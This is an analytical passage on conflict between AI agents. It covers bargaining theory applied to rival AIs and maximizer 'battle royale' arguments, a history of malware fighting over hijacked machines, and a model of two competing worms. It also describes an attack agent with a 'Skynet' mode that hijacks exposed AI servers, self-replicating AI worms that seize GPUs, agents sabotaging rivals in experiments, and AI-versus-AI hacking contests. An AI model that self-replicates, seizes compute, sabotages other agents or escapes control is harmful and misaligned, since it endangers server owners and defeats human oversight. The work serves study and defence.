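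Fearon shows that this commitment problem arises only when going first improves a side's chance of winning. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, the bargaining range gets narrower but the commitment problem doesn't appear. In hacking, surprise plausibly does improve an agent's odds, since the agent can use a flaw before its rival fixes it and then lock the rival out. But an agent with copies or backups on several networks is hard to knock out in one attack, and whatever survives can hit back.

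Slow attribution makes attacks less risky and settlements harder to enforce. An attacker that expects to stay anonymous for weeks has less retaliation to fear. Neither side can punish a breach of the settlement if it doesn't know who was responsible, and a third party could attack one side and let it blame the other.

Fearon is fairly sceptical that first-strike advantages cause wars alone. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, they don't seem to have thought war was inevitable whatever deal they made. Fearon thinks these advantages more plausibly make other problems worse. If A's chance of winning were 0.65 when striking first and 0.55 when struck first, the range of deals both sides prefer to fighting would run from 0.55 to 0.65, half its original width. A smaller disagreement about the odds would then be enough to start a fight.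 Among AI agents too, first-strike advantages seem more likely to worsen other problems than to cause fights alone.

Language models often strike first when a game rewards it. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had models choose each round between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as one attacked. From best to worst, the outcomes for a model were attacking a passive opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while passive. Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version, divided equally among GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

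| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who knew there would be ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who could send messages | 42.5% |

In the basic version, the fighting almost always started in the first round. The models rarely waited to see what the other would do.

Most of the increase with three players could come from having one more player who might attack. If each player attacked just as often as before, independently of the others, a third player would raise the rate from 65% to about 79%. More rivals would still mean more conflict, even if they didn't make any agent more nervous or aggressive.

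More surprisingly, messages prevented a good number of fights, even though they weren't binding and a purely selfish player should have ignored them. Perhaps models trained on human writing take promises more seriously than the theory predicts. The game also gave the players nothing to divide, so we can learn about the fear of a first strike from it, but very little about bargaining.

### When one side is getting stronger

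A deal can also fail because one side will soon be strong enough to ignore it. Suppose the prize is worth 1 this year and 1 next year, and whoever wins a fight this year keeps it for both years. A's chance of winning is 0.6 now but will fall to 0.1 by next year because B is improving quickly. As before, a fight leaves each side 0.1 worse off.

Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to A. If A waits, a fight next year will be worth nothing to it (0.1 − 0.1), so B will be able to keep everything. Even if B handed over the whole of this year's prize, worth 1, A would do better by attacking. B could also promise A 0.2 of next year's prize, which would leave both better off than a fight. But A knows that B will have no reason to keep that promise next year.

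Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war in this way. Goldstein expects AI to produce such shifts, because more data and computing power reliably improve models, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may help to build better ones. But if two rival AI systems improve at the same pace, neither has a reason to attack before the other becomes too strong. The danger would come when one side is about to get a much better model and the other isn't.

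The side that is falling behind may also not know what the leader intends to do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this for two states competing over powerful AI. The leading state knows whether it would abuse a decisive advantage, but its rival doesn't, and the rival has to decide whether to attack before the leader gains that advantage. A leader that would never abuse its advantage needs more than promises to show this, since a dangerous leader would make the same promises.

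The 2022 "battle royale" essay uses this reasoning to argue that weak AIs may be the most eager to attack. If new rivals appear faster than an AI can improve, its chances will never be better than they are today, so it might as well attack now, even with a 1% chance of success. The same applies to an old version about to be replaced by one with different goals. If that is right, we should expect many failed attacks before a successful one. The failures would be useful warnings, though each could still do some damage.

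### Damage the fighters don't count

The costs in these examples include only the fighters' own losses. Suppose the fight in the first-strike example also cut off services to millions of people, and that this harm was ten times the value of the prize. A would still need 0.65 and B would still concede at most 0.55. Neither side counts the harm to everybody else, so it doesn't deter them from fighting.

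Fearon's paper mentions a similar problem with governments but doesn't pursue it. Leaders may find a war worthwhile if they enjoy the benefits while the population suffers the harm. Clifton makes a similar point about AI, that a conflict can be terrible for people without doing much harm to the AI systems.

If the fighters need the internet too, damage to it can make a settlement possible again. Suppose the damage adds 0.05 to each side's loss from fighting, bringing it to 0.15. A now needs 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.6, and B will concede up to 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6. They can settle only at exactly 0.6, where both are indifferent between keeping the deal and breaking it. A slightly bigger loss would allow a range of settlements. The same 0.05 would also make a settlement possible in the earlier example of two overconfident rivals, but only at exactly 0.65.

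This is the best reason to think that rival AI systems would avoid wrecking the internet, but it holds only if both need the internet. If A has moved everything important to a private network, it loses nothing extra when the internet is damaged and still needs 0.65, while B will concede only 0.6, so they fight. The sides also have to foresee the damage, which they may fail to do. For example, the agents that knocked out OpenAI's repository were relying on it at the time. The incentive to avoid damage is weaker still with many rivals, because each can reason that its own attacks add little to the damage the others are doing.

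Rivals that do fight might at least agree to limits. Goldstein, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, argues that limits in war depend on focal points, obvious lines that each side expects the other to respect, such as a river or the ban on using nuclear weapons. In a simple game Goldstein uses to illustrate this, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

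Goldstein worries that AIs and people have too little in common to find such lines, since an AI may have no cities or civilians to protect. Two AI systems would have less trouble. They might both depend on the domain name system, for example, and leaving it alone is a simple enough rule. But they have no history of following that rule, and it's much harder to see who has broken it in a network than to see who has crossed a physical boundary such as a river.

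### Must AIs with unlimited goals fight until one is left?

Some people think bargaining is hopeless for AIs that want as much of something as possible. The battle royale essay gives the example of one AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into pencils. Anything one gets is a loss to the other. The essay concludes that they are mortal enemies and that a world with many such AIs will end in a fight to the death among all of them.

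The AIs could divide the universe instead of fighting. One reader of the essay suggested a 70:30 split based on their relative power, or a compromise goal that both would pursue.

In the bargaining model, an AI that wants everything can still accept less. If a paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning the universe, but fighting loses it the equivalent of 10% of the universe whether or not it wins, it can expect to get half the universe on average by fighting. It would make more paperclips with a guaranteed 60%. The same calculation applies to two companies arguing over a server.

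The battle royale argument is stronger if the AIs like to gamble. Suppose each values a share at its square, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. With the original odds and costs, A would need about 71% of the prize to prefer a settlement and B about 55%, which add up to more than the whole prize. They could still avoid the costs of fighting by drawing lots, with A given a 60% chance of taking everything, but the loser would have to accept getting nothing.

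So even here, the outcome depends on whether the AIs can commit to a deal. In the essay's account, alliances would collapse because whoever attacks first gains an edge, and because the only third party able to punish a traitor would be another AI with its own plans. This is Fearon's gunslinger problem, and it could be serious. But it can arise even if no AI has unlimited goals, and AIs that do have them might still avoid it.

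In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous A. Nobody makes the more extreme argument that if even one AI exists to hunt down other AIs, all the others must attack first too, so war is close to certain. This doesn't follow. The others would have reason to attack a known hunter, perhaps together, but they would have reason to attack one another only if they couldn't tell which of them was the hunter. A. Nobody also expects the war to be so fast and well hidden that people would notice only some unexplained failures of AI systems. It's hard to see what evidence could count against that. Such a war might also damage the internet less than a long one would.

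Most agents today have limited jobs. An agent that has to rewrite a backend, for example, has no use for other computers once the backend works.

### Could AIs bargain better than people?

There is a decent argument that AIs would be better than people at avoiding pointless fights. A government can't prove that its leader is sincere by letting rivals examine the leader's mind. Clifton suggests that AIs could do something close to this by copying themselves and letting rivals inspect the copies.

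The copies could also inspect each other and report only what the two sides need to reach a deal. An agent with secret exploits could then show its rival that it would probably win, without revealing how. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Di Giovanni and Clifton study agents that can read one another's code and make commitments that depend on what they find. In Clifton's version, an agent reveals its military secrets only after the other side has committed not to use them against it.

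Clifton describes a "value handshake" as a way to address commitment problems. Two AIs build a new system whose goal is to carry out their treaty, then hand control to it, so they don't have to trust each other to follow the treaty. In the first-strike example, this would prevent either side from going back on the 0.6 deal.

Clifton also gives three reasons for doubt. Designing such transparent systems may take time, and an AI that stops to do it could fall behind a rival that doesn't. Early AIs may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another or build trustworthy successors. And some systems may be too complex for anyone to check.

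The second doubt applies rather well to the agents of 2026. They can break into companies, but the closest they have come to proving anything about themselves is the signing scheme on OpenAI's message board, which showed only that two messages had the same author.

A more basic problem with inspection is that an agent that receives a copy of its rival has to know that the copy is genuine, not a peaceful-looking fake. The secrets involved are also hard to protect. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that parties generally can't credibly promise not to exploit information once they have seen it, and that the problem is especially acute among AI agents, which can process and exploit information at scale. The other side can rely on an agent's promise to forget an exploit only to the extent that it can check that the agent has forgotten it.

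Even perfect honesty and unbreakable promises wouldn't prevent every fight. In the first example, any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both sides than fighting. Before they talk, A might bind itself to accept nothing below 0.65, hoping that B will give in, while B binds itself to concede nothing above 0.55 for the same reason. Both demands lie inside the bargaining range, and either would have worked against a flexible opponent, but no share satisfies both, so the two sides fight.

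Clifton calls these incompatible commitments, and better ways of making commitments don't solve the problem. One remedy is for each side to add a fallback, so that if their first demands clash, they bargain again. But both have to think of this before they commit.

Agents that can make binding commitments can also make more believable threats. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Ransomware works better if the criminal can guarantee to restore the data once paid. Clifton warns that making agents modestly better at committing could make conflict worse overall, because more of them would make threats and then carry them out.

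Training could create another obstacle to settlement. If developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can improve its score by hurting the others, even if it does itself some harm. Clifton compares this to the way evolution may have selected for spite. A spiteful agent places some value on the damage a fight does to its rival, which offsets part of its own losses and leaves fewer deals that both sides would prefer to fighting.

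This is nearly all theory, so it is hard to say how much it matters in practice. The truces in Anthropic's experiment also show that capable agents can sometimes settle without inspection or binding commitments, at least with copies of themselves. But Hammond and colleagues argue that bargaining failures come from the parties' incentives rather than a lack of ability, so smarter AI won't necessarily fix them.

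*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* goes further and argues that it isn't safe to leave the problem to the AI systems, even if each faithfully serves its developer. It argues that the developers are better placed to solve it, either by building compatible systems or by building a single one together. The developers would also have to bargain, and would have many of the same reasons to bluff, but they could bargain before their systems had made any commitments.

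## How rival programs compete for the same machines

Malicious programs have been fighting over computers for more than twenty years. Each hijacked machine has limited resources, so an intruder that shares it gets less.

### Why intruders evict one another

If two cryptocurrency miners (programs that use processor time to earn digital money) run on one server, each gets roughly half the processor. Two botnets that use the same home router to flood targets with traffic must share its upload speed. Passwords are a partial exception, since two thieves can copy the same file, but once one of them uses the passwords, the owner may change them. A second intruder also makes the machine slower and its traffic more suspicious, so the owner is more likely to notice and remove both intruders.

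An intruder therefore gains by removing any rival already on the machine and fixing the flaw it used to get in. Trend Micro describes a 2026 miner that kills programs using network ports that miners commonly use, deletes accounts left behind by earlier mining campaigns, and installs two watchdog programs that can download it again if someone removes it. The agents in Anthropic's backend experiment devised much the same methods to lock out their colleagues.

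### From Core War to BrickerBot

Core War, a game A. K. Dewdney introduced in *Scientific American* in 1984, is a laboratory version of this competition. Two programs sit in the same simulated memory and take turns running one instruction. A program loses when it can no longer run, usually because the other has overwritten part of it. Players found that no strategy was best against all others. Programs that copied themselves tended to beat programs that overwrote evenly spaced memory locations. Those tended to beat programs that searched for the enemy first, and the searchers tended to beat the copiers. Unlike a conflict on real networks, the game has no bystanders and no owner who might switch the computer off.

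Real worms have both. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows. About a week later another worm, Welchia, began using the same flaw to get in, delete Blaster and install Microsoft's fix. It looked for new machines by sending out huge numbers of short test messages, and this traffic, together with the downloads, clogged the networks it was supposed to be helping. It disrupted the US Navy's intranet and check-in at Air Canada. (Slammer had clogged networks that January without any rival.)

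In early 2004, Netsky, a worm that spread by email, removed two other email worms, Bagle and MyDoom, from the computers it infected. Bagle's creators responded with new versions, and the two sides insulted each other in their code. For everyone else, the result was mostly a stream of new variants and more infected email.

The fight then moved to cheap internet-connected devices. Mirai, the botnet behind the 2016 attack on Dyn, logged in to cameras and routers with their factory passwords, killed competing malware and shut off the remote login it had used. It controlled about 600,000 devices at its peak. Hajime, which appeared in autumn 2016, got into the same kinds of devices and blocked the routes that Mirai used, but apparently never attacked anyone. Kaspersky, a security firm, counted nearly 300,000 devices under Hajime's control in April 2017. Both programs lived only in memory, so restarting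 an infected device removed the program and left the device open to whichever one found it next.

BrickerBot, which researchers reported that same month, destroyed the software on insecure devices, making them useless to their owners as well as to every botnet. Its self-declared author claimed more than ten million victims, a figure nobody could check.

Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy (2007), in *Encounter-based worms*, classify these contests by whether one worm or both can act against the other. In a one-sided contest, such as Welchia against Blaster, one worm can remove the other and protect uninfected machines from it. In a two-sided contest, each worm blocks the other from machines it has already infected. Neither can remove its rival, so the speed at which each spreads matters most.

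### Aisuru and the competition for devices

The largest recent contest was over routers, cameras and video recorders. By October 2025, the Aisuru botnet had "steadily outcompeted virtually all other" botnets of such devices, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), and its attacks used an estimated 300,000 devices. One attack that month peaked at 29.6 terabits per second. If the load was spread evenly, each device sent about 100 megabits per second, which is probably close to the full upload capacity of many home connections and would have left almost no bandwidth for a second botnet on the same device.

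The attacks also affected the internet providers that the traffic came from. SC Media's *US ISP hosted IoT devices fuel Aisuru DDoS botnet* cites one engineer's report of 500 gigabits of attack traffic through Comcast's network alone. Nearly a dozen of the 20 biggest sources were American providers. KrebsOnSecurity reported that having so many infected devices on a few networks made it harder to limit the harm to other customers.

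Aisuru's operators used it in October 2025 to start a second botnet, Kimwolf, which could reach devices behind a home router's protection. Most of the devices it infected were cheap Android television boxes. A security firm published Kimwolf's method on 2 January 2026. This slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) reports that several new botnets then copied the method and competed for the same devices. In March the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets. The four had infected at least 3 million devices. The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026) notes that the operators had been selling other criminals access to the botnets. Each device they lost to a rival therefore left them with less to sell.

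Most of the harm in these cases came from what the winning programs did with the machines they took over, rather than from the fight over them. Welchia and BrickerBot are the clearer examples of damage from the fighting itself, and both were supposed to help the public.

### A model of two worms

A simple model helps to explain which program wins these contests. Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy (2007), in *On the Performance Evaluation of Encounter-based Worm Interactions Based on Node Characteristics*, give equations for a worm that can take machines from another, but they leave out clean-up by owners. *Discrete-Time Two-Strain Epidemic Dynamics on Complex Networks* (2025) has equations for two competing infections with recovery, but neither infection can take over the other's hosts. The model below includes both takeover and recovery.

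Suppose worm A can remove worm B from a machine, but B cannot remove A. The letters A and B also stand for the number of machines each worm holds.

Change in A per day = a × A × F/N + k × A × B/N − c × A

Change in B per day = b × B × F/N − k × A × B/N − c × B

- N is the number of vulnerable machines, and F is the number that neither worm holds (N − A − B).
- The spread rates, a and b, are how many machines one infected machine would capture per day if all the others were free.
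- The takeover rate, k, is how many machines one of A's machines would capture per day if B held all the others.
- The clean-up rate, c, is the share of infected machines that owners clean per day. Owners don't fix the flaw, so a cleaned machine becomes free again, as with Mirai.

In an invented example, two programs compete for 90,000 machines. A spreads slowly (a = 0.4) and B spreads quickly (b = 1), but A takes over B's machines at a rate of 0.3. Owners clean 20% of infected machines a day. At equilibrium, A holds 40,000 machines, B holds 20,000, and 30,000 are free.

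It settles there because each program's daily gains and losses cancel out. Each day A captures about 5,300 free machines and takes 2,700 from B, while owners clean 8,000 of A's machines. B captures about 6,700 free machines but loses 2,700 to A and 4,000 to clean-up.

Changing the takeover and clean-up rates changes who survives. The last column assumes that the worms search by trying internet addresses at random.

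| Takeover rate | Clean-up per day | A's machines | B's machines | Probes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 72,000 | 3.4 billion |
| 0.3 | 10% | 67,500 | 0 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.3 | 20% | 40,000 | 20,000 | 1.7 billion |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0 | 54,000 | 2.6 billion |

If neither worm can evict the other, the one with the higher spread rate relative to its clean-up rate survives and the other dies out. *May the Best Meme Win!* (2013) proves this for two viruses on the same network, where even a slight advantage is enough. If worm A can evict worm B but not the reverse, and no machines are cleaned up, A would eventually win however slowly it spread, because B would run out of free machines to infect while A kept evicting it.

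Clean-up lets B survive by producing a steady supply of free machines, which B usually reaches first. In this example, only A survives if owners clean less than about 13% of infected machines a day. Both worms persist between 13% and 33%, and above 33% only B survives. At 100%, B dies out too. Moderately better clean-up can therefore help the faster worm. When the rate doubles from 20% to 40%, the total number of infected machines falls from 60,000 to 54,000, but B's share of them rises from a third to all of them. Fixing the flaw doesn't have this side effect, because it permanently takes machines away from both worms.

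Removing only A has a similar effect. If the police shut A down and nothing else changes, B grows from 20,000 machines to 72,000. Something like this may have happened in September 2025. Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru* reports that, just after American authorities dismantled a botnet called RapperBot, the network company Lumen saw Aisuru jump from about 50,000 machines a day to nearly 200,000 within days. The timing suggests that Aisuru took over RapperBot's old devices, though it might have grown anyway.

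The model assumes that all machines are alike and that any machine can reach any other. Real networks are less uniform. *Competitive epidemic networks with multiple survival-of-the-fittest outcomes* (2021) describes a case where either of two viruses can win, depending on how many machines each starts with. *May the Best Meme Win!* finds that both can survive if they spread by different routes, especially if the best-connected machines on one route are not the best-connected on the other.

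### How the searching traffic grows

A worm that probes random addresses mostly finds nothing. The older and still common addressing system has about 4.3 billion addresses, so hitting one of 90,000 vulnerable machines takes about 48,000 probes on average. Each machine infected by B sends about one probe every two seconds. B's total probing rate doubles roughly every 21 hours at first, along with the number of infections, and levels off when free machines run short.

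Rivalry doesn't necessarily increase this traffic. In the table, the two worms together send half as many probes as B alone would, because A limits B's spread and probes less often than B does.

The traffic gets worse when worms compete on speed. Suppose B's author, worried about a slightly faster rival, doubles B's rate of probing, with clean-up at 20% and no takeovers. B ends up with 81,000 machines instead of 72,000, a gain of 12.5%, while its probes rise by 125%, from 3.4 billion a day to 7.7 billion. The extra probing gains B little if it is alone, but when there is a rival it can decide which of them survives. Every worm's author therefore has an incentive to probe faster, and other people's networks have to carry the extra traffic.

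In this example, 3.4 billion probes a day at 60 bytes each come to about 200 gigabytes across the whole internet, which nobody would notice. A worm that sent thousands of probes a second from each machine would be noticed, particularly if most of them went through one organisation's network, as roughly happened with Welchia.

### An agent that looks for other people's AI

In October 2026 the security firm Symantec described an attack agent that depends on stolen AI. Symantec had captured the agent's instructions over the summer with a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an AI service left open to the internet. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the operators sent the decoy all their instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out at its owner's expense.

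The instructions came with about 74 tools and included a "Skynet" mode, in which the model was to run for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. It was told to find targets, break into them, steal passwords and databases, and install cryptocurrency miners. It was also told to keep reinfecting the same systems, according to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026). Operators only need to give that instruction if they expect to lose control of machines, whether to the owners or to other intruders.

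The agent could also search for more exposed AI services and leaked access keys. Symantec concluded that it was meant to sustain itself, "with each compromise capable of funding the next", as quoted in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. It is unclear whether the agent ever did so. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that Symantec's decoy did not run the tools. Symantec did not say how many victims there were, and it found nothing new in the individual techniques. The agent's instructions are good evidence of what criminals want to build, but they don't show that it works.

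Skynet's operators have many competitors for exposed AI services. Symantec's decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly searches for open models or attempts to use stolen keys. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) recorded 35,000 attack sessions against such services in December 2025 and January 2026, in a campaign that sold the stolen access. Infobae describes three more operators who took over exposed AI servers between March and May, one of whom used an attack program against a French auction site. Ordinary cryptocurrency miners also target these servers, and Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* describes one caught on another decoy.

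Unlike the attackers in older contests, somebody who hijacks a model may only send it questions, without controlling the machine it runs on, and so can't easily keep others out. Several hijackers can use the same model until it becomes too slow for any of them. This looks more like the overloaded job queue in Anthropic's laboratory than the fight between Netsky and Bagle. A hijacker who wanted sole use of the model would also have to break into the server, and could then evict rivals by the old methods.

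### Worms that work out their own attacks

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of exploits. Once a machine's owner or a rival worm has closed the flaws they target, the worm can't get back in. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that instead examines each machine it reaches, plans an attack, and tries another if the first fails. It runs on an open-weight model from 2025.

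They released it 15 times in an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 machines, and left it alone for seven days each time. On average it gained high-level access to 23 machines and copied itself to 20. Only 44% of its individual attacks succeeded, and most of the failures came from mistakes the model made in the attack code. But the copies kept trying, and one often broke into a machine where another had failed.

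The researchers also included three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. The worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts when given published information about those flaws.

In the two-worm model, a worm that can look for new flaws should have a higher takeover rate. If the worm already on a machine has patched the flaw it used to get in, that keeps out a rival that knows only that flaw, but not one that can look for another. Even a worm that spreads slowly could then survive by taking over machines that faster, simpler worms had captured. Guan and colleagues didn't test this, because theirs was the only worm on the network.

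They did, however, give the worm's copies a way to avoid fighting one another. Each copy reserves a target before attacking it, skips machines that another copy already holds, and shares any passwords it finds. Worms with different owners would not share such a register. A rival that learned how the copies recognise a taken machine could even imitate the sign so that they left it alone, much as one of Anthropic's agents planned to disguise its backend as a competitor's.

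The network was easy to attack because every machine had at least one flaw the worm could exploit, and none ran antivirus software or any active defence. On a real network, the worm would have to find the vulnerable machines among many secure ones while someone was trying to stop it.

### Computing power as the prize and the weak point

The worm also needed a powerful chip. Botnets can run on doorbells and television boxes, but a capable language model usually needs a graphics processing unit (GPU). The model in Guan and colleagues' worm fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Machines without one had to send their queries to machines that had one.

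Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, sees this as good news. Companies that sell access to models can watch for attacks and cut attackers off. Attackers who use open-weight models avoid that but must pay for the computing. Lee says that either constraint is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet" (Sabin, 2026, *The agents that could take over the internet — or not*).

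Skynet and the experimental worm are both attempts to escape that constraint by stealing computing power. Infobae cites a count from early 2026 of 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for hosting AI models. About half could carry out actions as well as produce text. The total is far smaller than the 3 million devices in the botnets that police disrupted in March, and many of the servers may be too weak to run a capable model. Most could also be secured quite easily with a password. Attackers didn't need a software flaw to use them, because Ollama doesn't require a password by default.

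A worm that carries its own model also has to move a very large file. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports the self-replication tests that Live Science described, which used deliberately vulnerable servers. The largest model the agents copied was about 119 gigabytes. Copying it twice would create more traffic than a full day of probing by worm B in the example above. Defenders can look for transfers of that size and for a sudden load on the GPUs, although companies that work with AI routinely move files that large.

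Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. In one test, a smaller model spread without help from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. If every copy made another each hour, one copy would become more than 175,000 within 18 hours. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion. They don't expect such growth in practice, because few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs, and finding ones that are also vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck. In their tests, they told the agents where to find the target.

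Fighting between AI-driven worms would probably concentrate on a small number of valuable machines. In Guan and colleagues' network, only 5 of the 33 machines were set up as GPU hosts. If the worm lost all its GPU machines, the rest would have no model to direct them, unless it held more GPUs elsewhere, as it did in these tests. The researchers' claim that disabling any subset of the captured machines would leave the worm running therefore can't be true of every subset. The worm also doesn't always succeed in getting GPUs. When the researchers tested that step separately, it set up a working model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts.

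A rival could target the same machines as a defender, but it would want to keep them. Every GPU it took would strengthen it and weaken its opponent, which is a good reason to strike first. The owners would lose their machines whichever side won, and those servers might also be running a hospital's or a bank's software.

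## How well AI systems can attack and defend against each other

To take over a rival's servers, an agent has to break in while the rival defends them and may be attacking the agent's own servers. Automated systems fought this way in public in 2016, and language models have since done so in a few small contests. But the strongest models have mostly demonstrated their abilities against networks that nobody was defending.

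### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016. Seven autonomous systems, none of them built on a language model, received the same programs to run. Each had to find flaws in the programs, patch its own copies and attack its opponents' copies.

In every round, the organisers scored each system on each program with a simple formula:

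Score = availability × security × success in attack

Availability measured whether the program still worked normally after patching. *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) explains that software would be easy to defend if a system could disable all of the software's functions. Security measured whether the program withstood attacks. The last factor, which the rules called "evaluation", measured how well a system could prove that its opponents' software had flaws.

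Because the formula multiplies these factors, a perfectly secure program that doesn't run scores zero. Some patches are also worse than the flaws they fix. Suppose a successful attack halves a program's score for the round, and rivals succeed in one of every five rounds. Leaving the flaw open then lowers the average score by 10%. A patch that blocks the attack but slows the program enough to lower its score by 15% is worse, because the slowdown affects every round.

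One competitor later simulated an entry that never patched or attacked anything, and concluded that it would have come third. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) relays this claim mainly as a warning about reducing security to a single number. The result may also mean that automated patching broke so much in 2016 that leaving software unpatched was often better.

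In DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, the systems no longer attacked each other. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), each system worked separately on programs from the organisers and lost points for incorrect patches. *SoK* (2026) reports that in the final, the organisers tested patches against the attacks that all the teams had found. One team's work could therefore expose a weakness in another's patch.

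### Language models on both sides

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested language models in a format closer to the 2016 contest. In each of 23 matches, two teams each received an identical vulnerable machine and had 15 minutes to protect it and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defenders had full control of their team's machine, while the attackers started with only their target's address.

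| Result | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and no intruder got in | 15.2% |

Defence looks about twice as easy as attack until the defender also has to keep its services running, and then its advantage disappears. (With only 46 teams, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either side.)

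Defenders caused much of their own trouble. They often disrupted a service by changing settings that had nothing to do with a flaw. Eleven of the matches had a winner. In ten of those, the two teams had equal attack scores, and the winner was the team whose services had stayed up better.

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes similar 20-minute matches between different models. GPT-5 did best, winning 40% of its matches, drawing 40% and losing 20%. Draws were the most common result overall. An agent earned about 260 points for keeping a service up for a whole match and 300 for taking full control of the opponent's machine, so it could score well without breaking in.

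In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Opus 4.6 attack several simulated networks, first undefended and then defended by a second AI system. On an undefended network of 30 machines, the attacker collected 20 of the 30 hidden flags in a one-hour session. A defender on a single machine made little difference. Defenders covering every machine cut the total to zero, and one agent managing the whole network did so for $1.31.

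They managed this by making every server unreachable. Under the Cyber Grand Challenge's formula, this perfect defence would have scored zero.

In tests on two networks that were more realistic, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker, with a full map of the network and the administrators' passwords. Without a defender, the attacker had needed 4 hours 11 minutes to take control of the first network, which imitated a technology company's. With a defender present, it needed 12 hours 9 minutes and captured 6 machines instead of 11, but it still won. The defender had changed the staff's passwords but left the factory password on the system that monitored the network. The attacker logged in to that system and found a new password in the records of the defender's commands.

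The second network imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender noticed the attack after 32 minutes, blocked it 16 minutes later and lost no machines. This was a good defence, but comparing it with the undefended run overstates its success. The attacker had needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over the same network without a defender, and the researchers stopped the defended run after about seven hours.

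A much smaller defending model also lost no machines there, mostly because the network already had strong passwords. On the technology company's network, that model detected the attacker sooner than Opus 4.6 had but then locked itself out of its own machine, and the attacker did as well as if there had been no defender.

All three sets of contests come from people at Alias Robotics, which makes its own security models, so it would be good for others to repeat them. Other studies of AI against AI are less like a real fight. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the attacker and defender take turns, and the defender reads the attacker's report before fixing the flaw. In *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (2025), Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues trained simulated attackers and defenders alternately. Each side could catch up by retraining after the other had improved,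 but in a real fight it might not have time.

### The strongest attackers and passive targets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks to test how far a model can carry an attack without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

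AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with better security and no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* counts 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

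Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both Astra models devised new techniques and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier networks.

The conditions favoured the models, however. The models ran without their usual safeguards. The machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI system was responding to intrusions. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge, although they still had no passwords. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it didn't show a model could evade a capable security team.

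A live defender would typically have had 15 hours to detect GPT-6.2 Astra. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.6 detected the attacker in about half an hour on one network and two hours on the other. But that attacker was noisy, making thousands of attempts to guess passwords on the technology company's network, and a more skilled attacker might be quieter.

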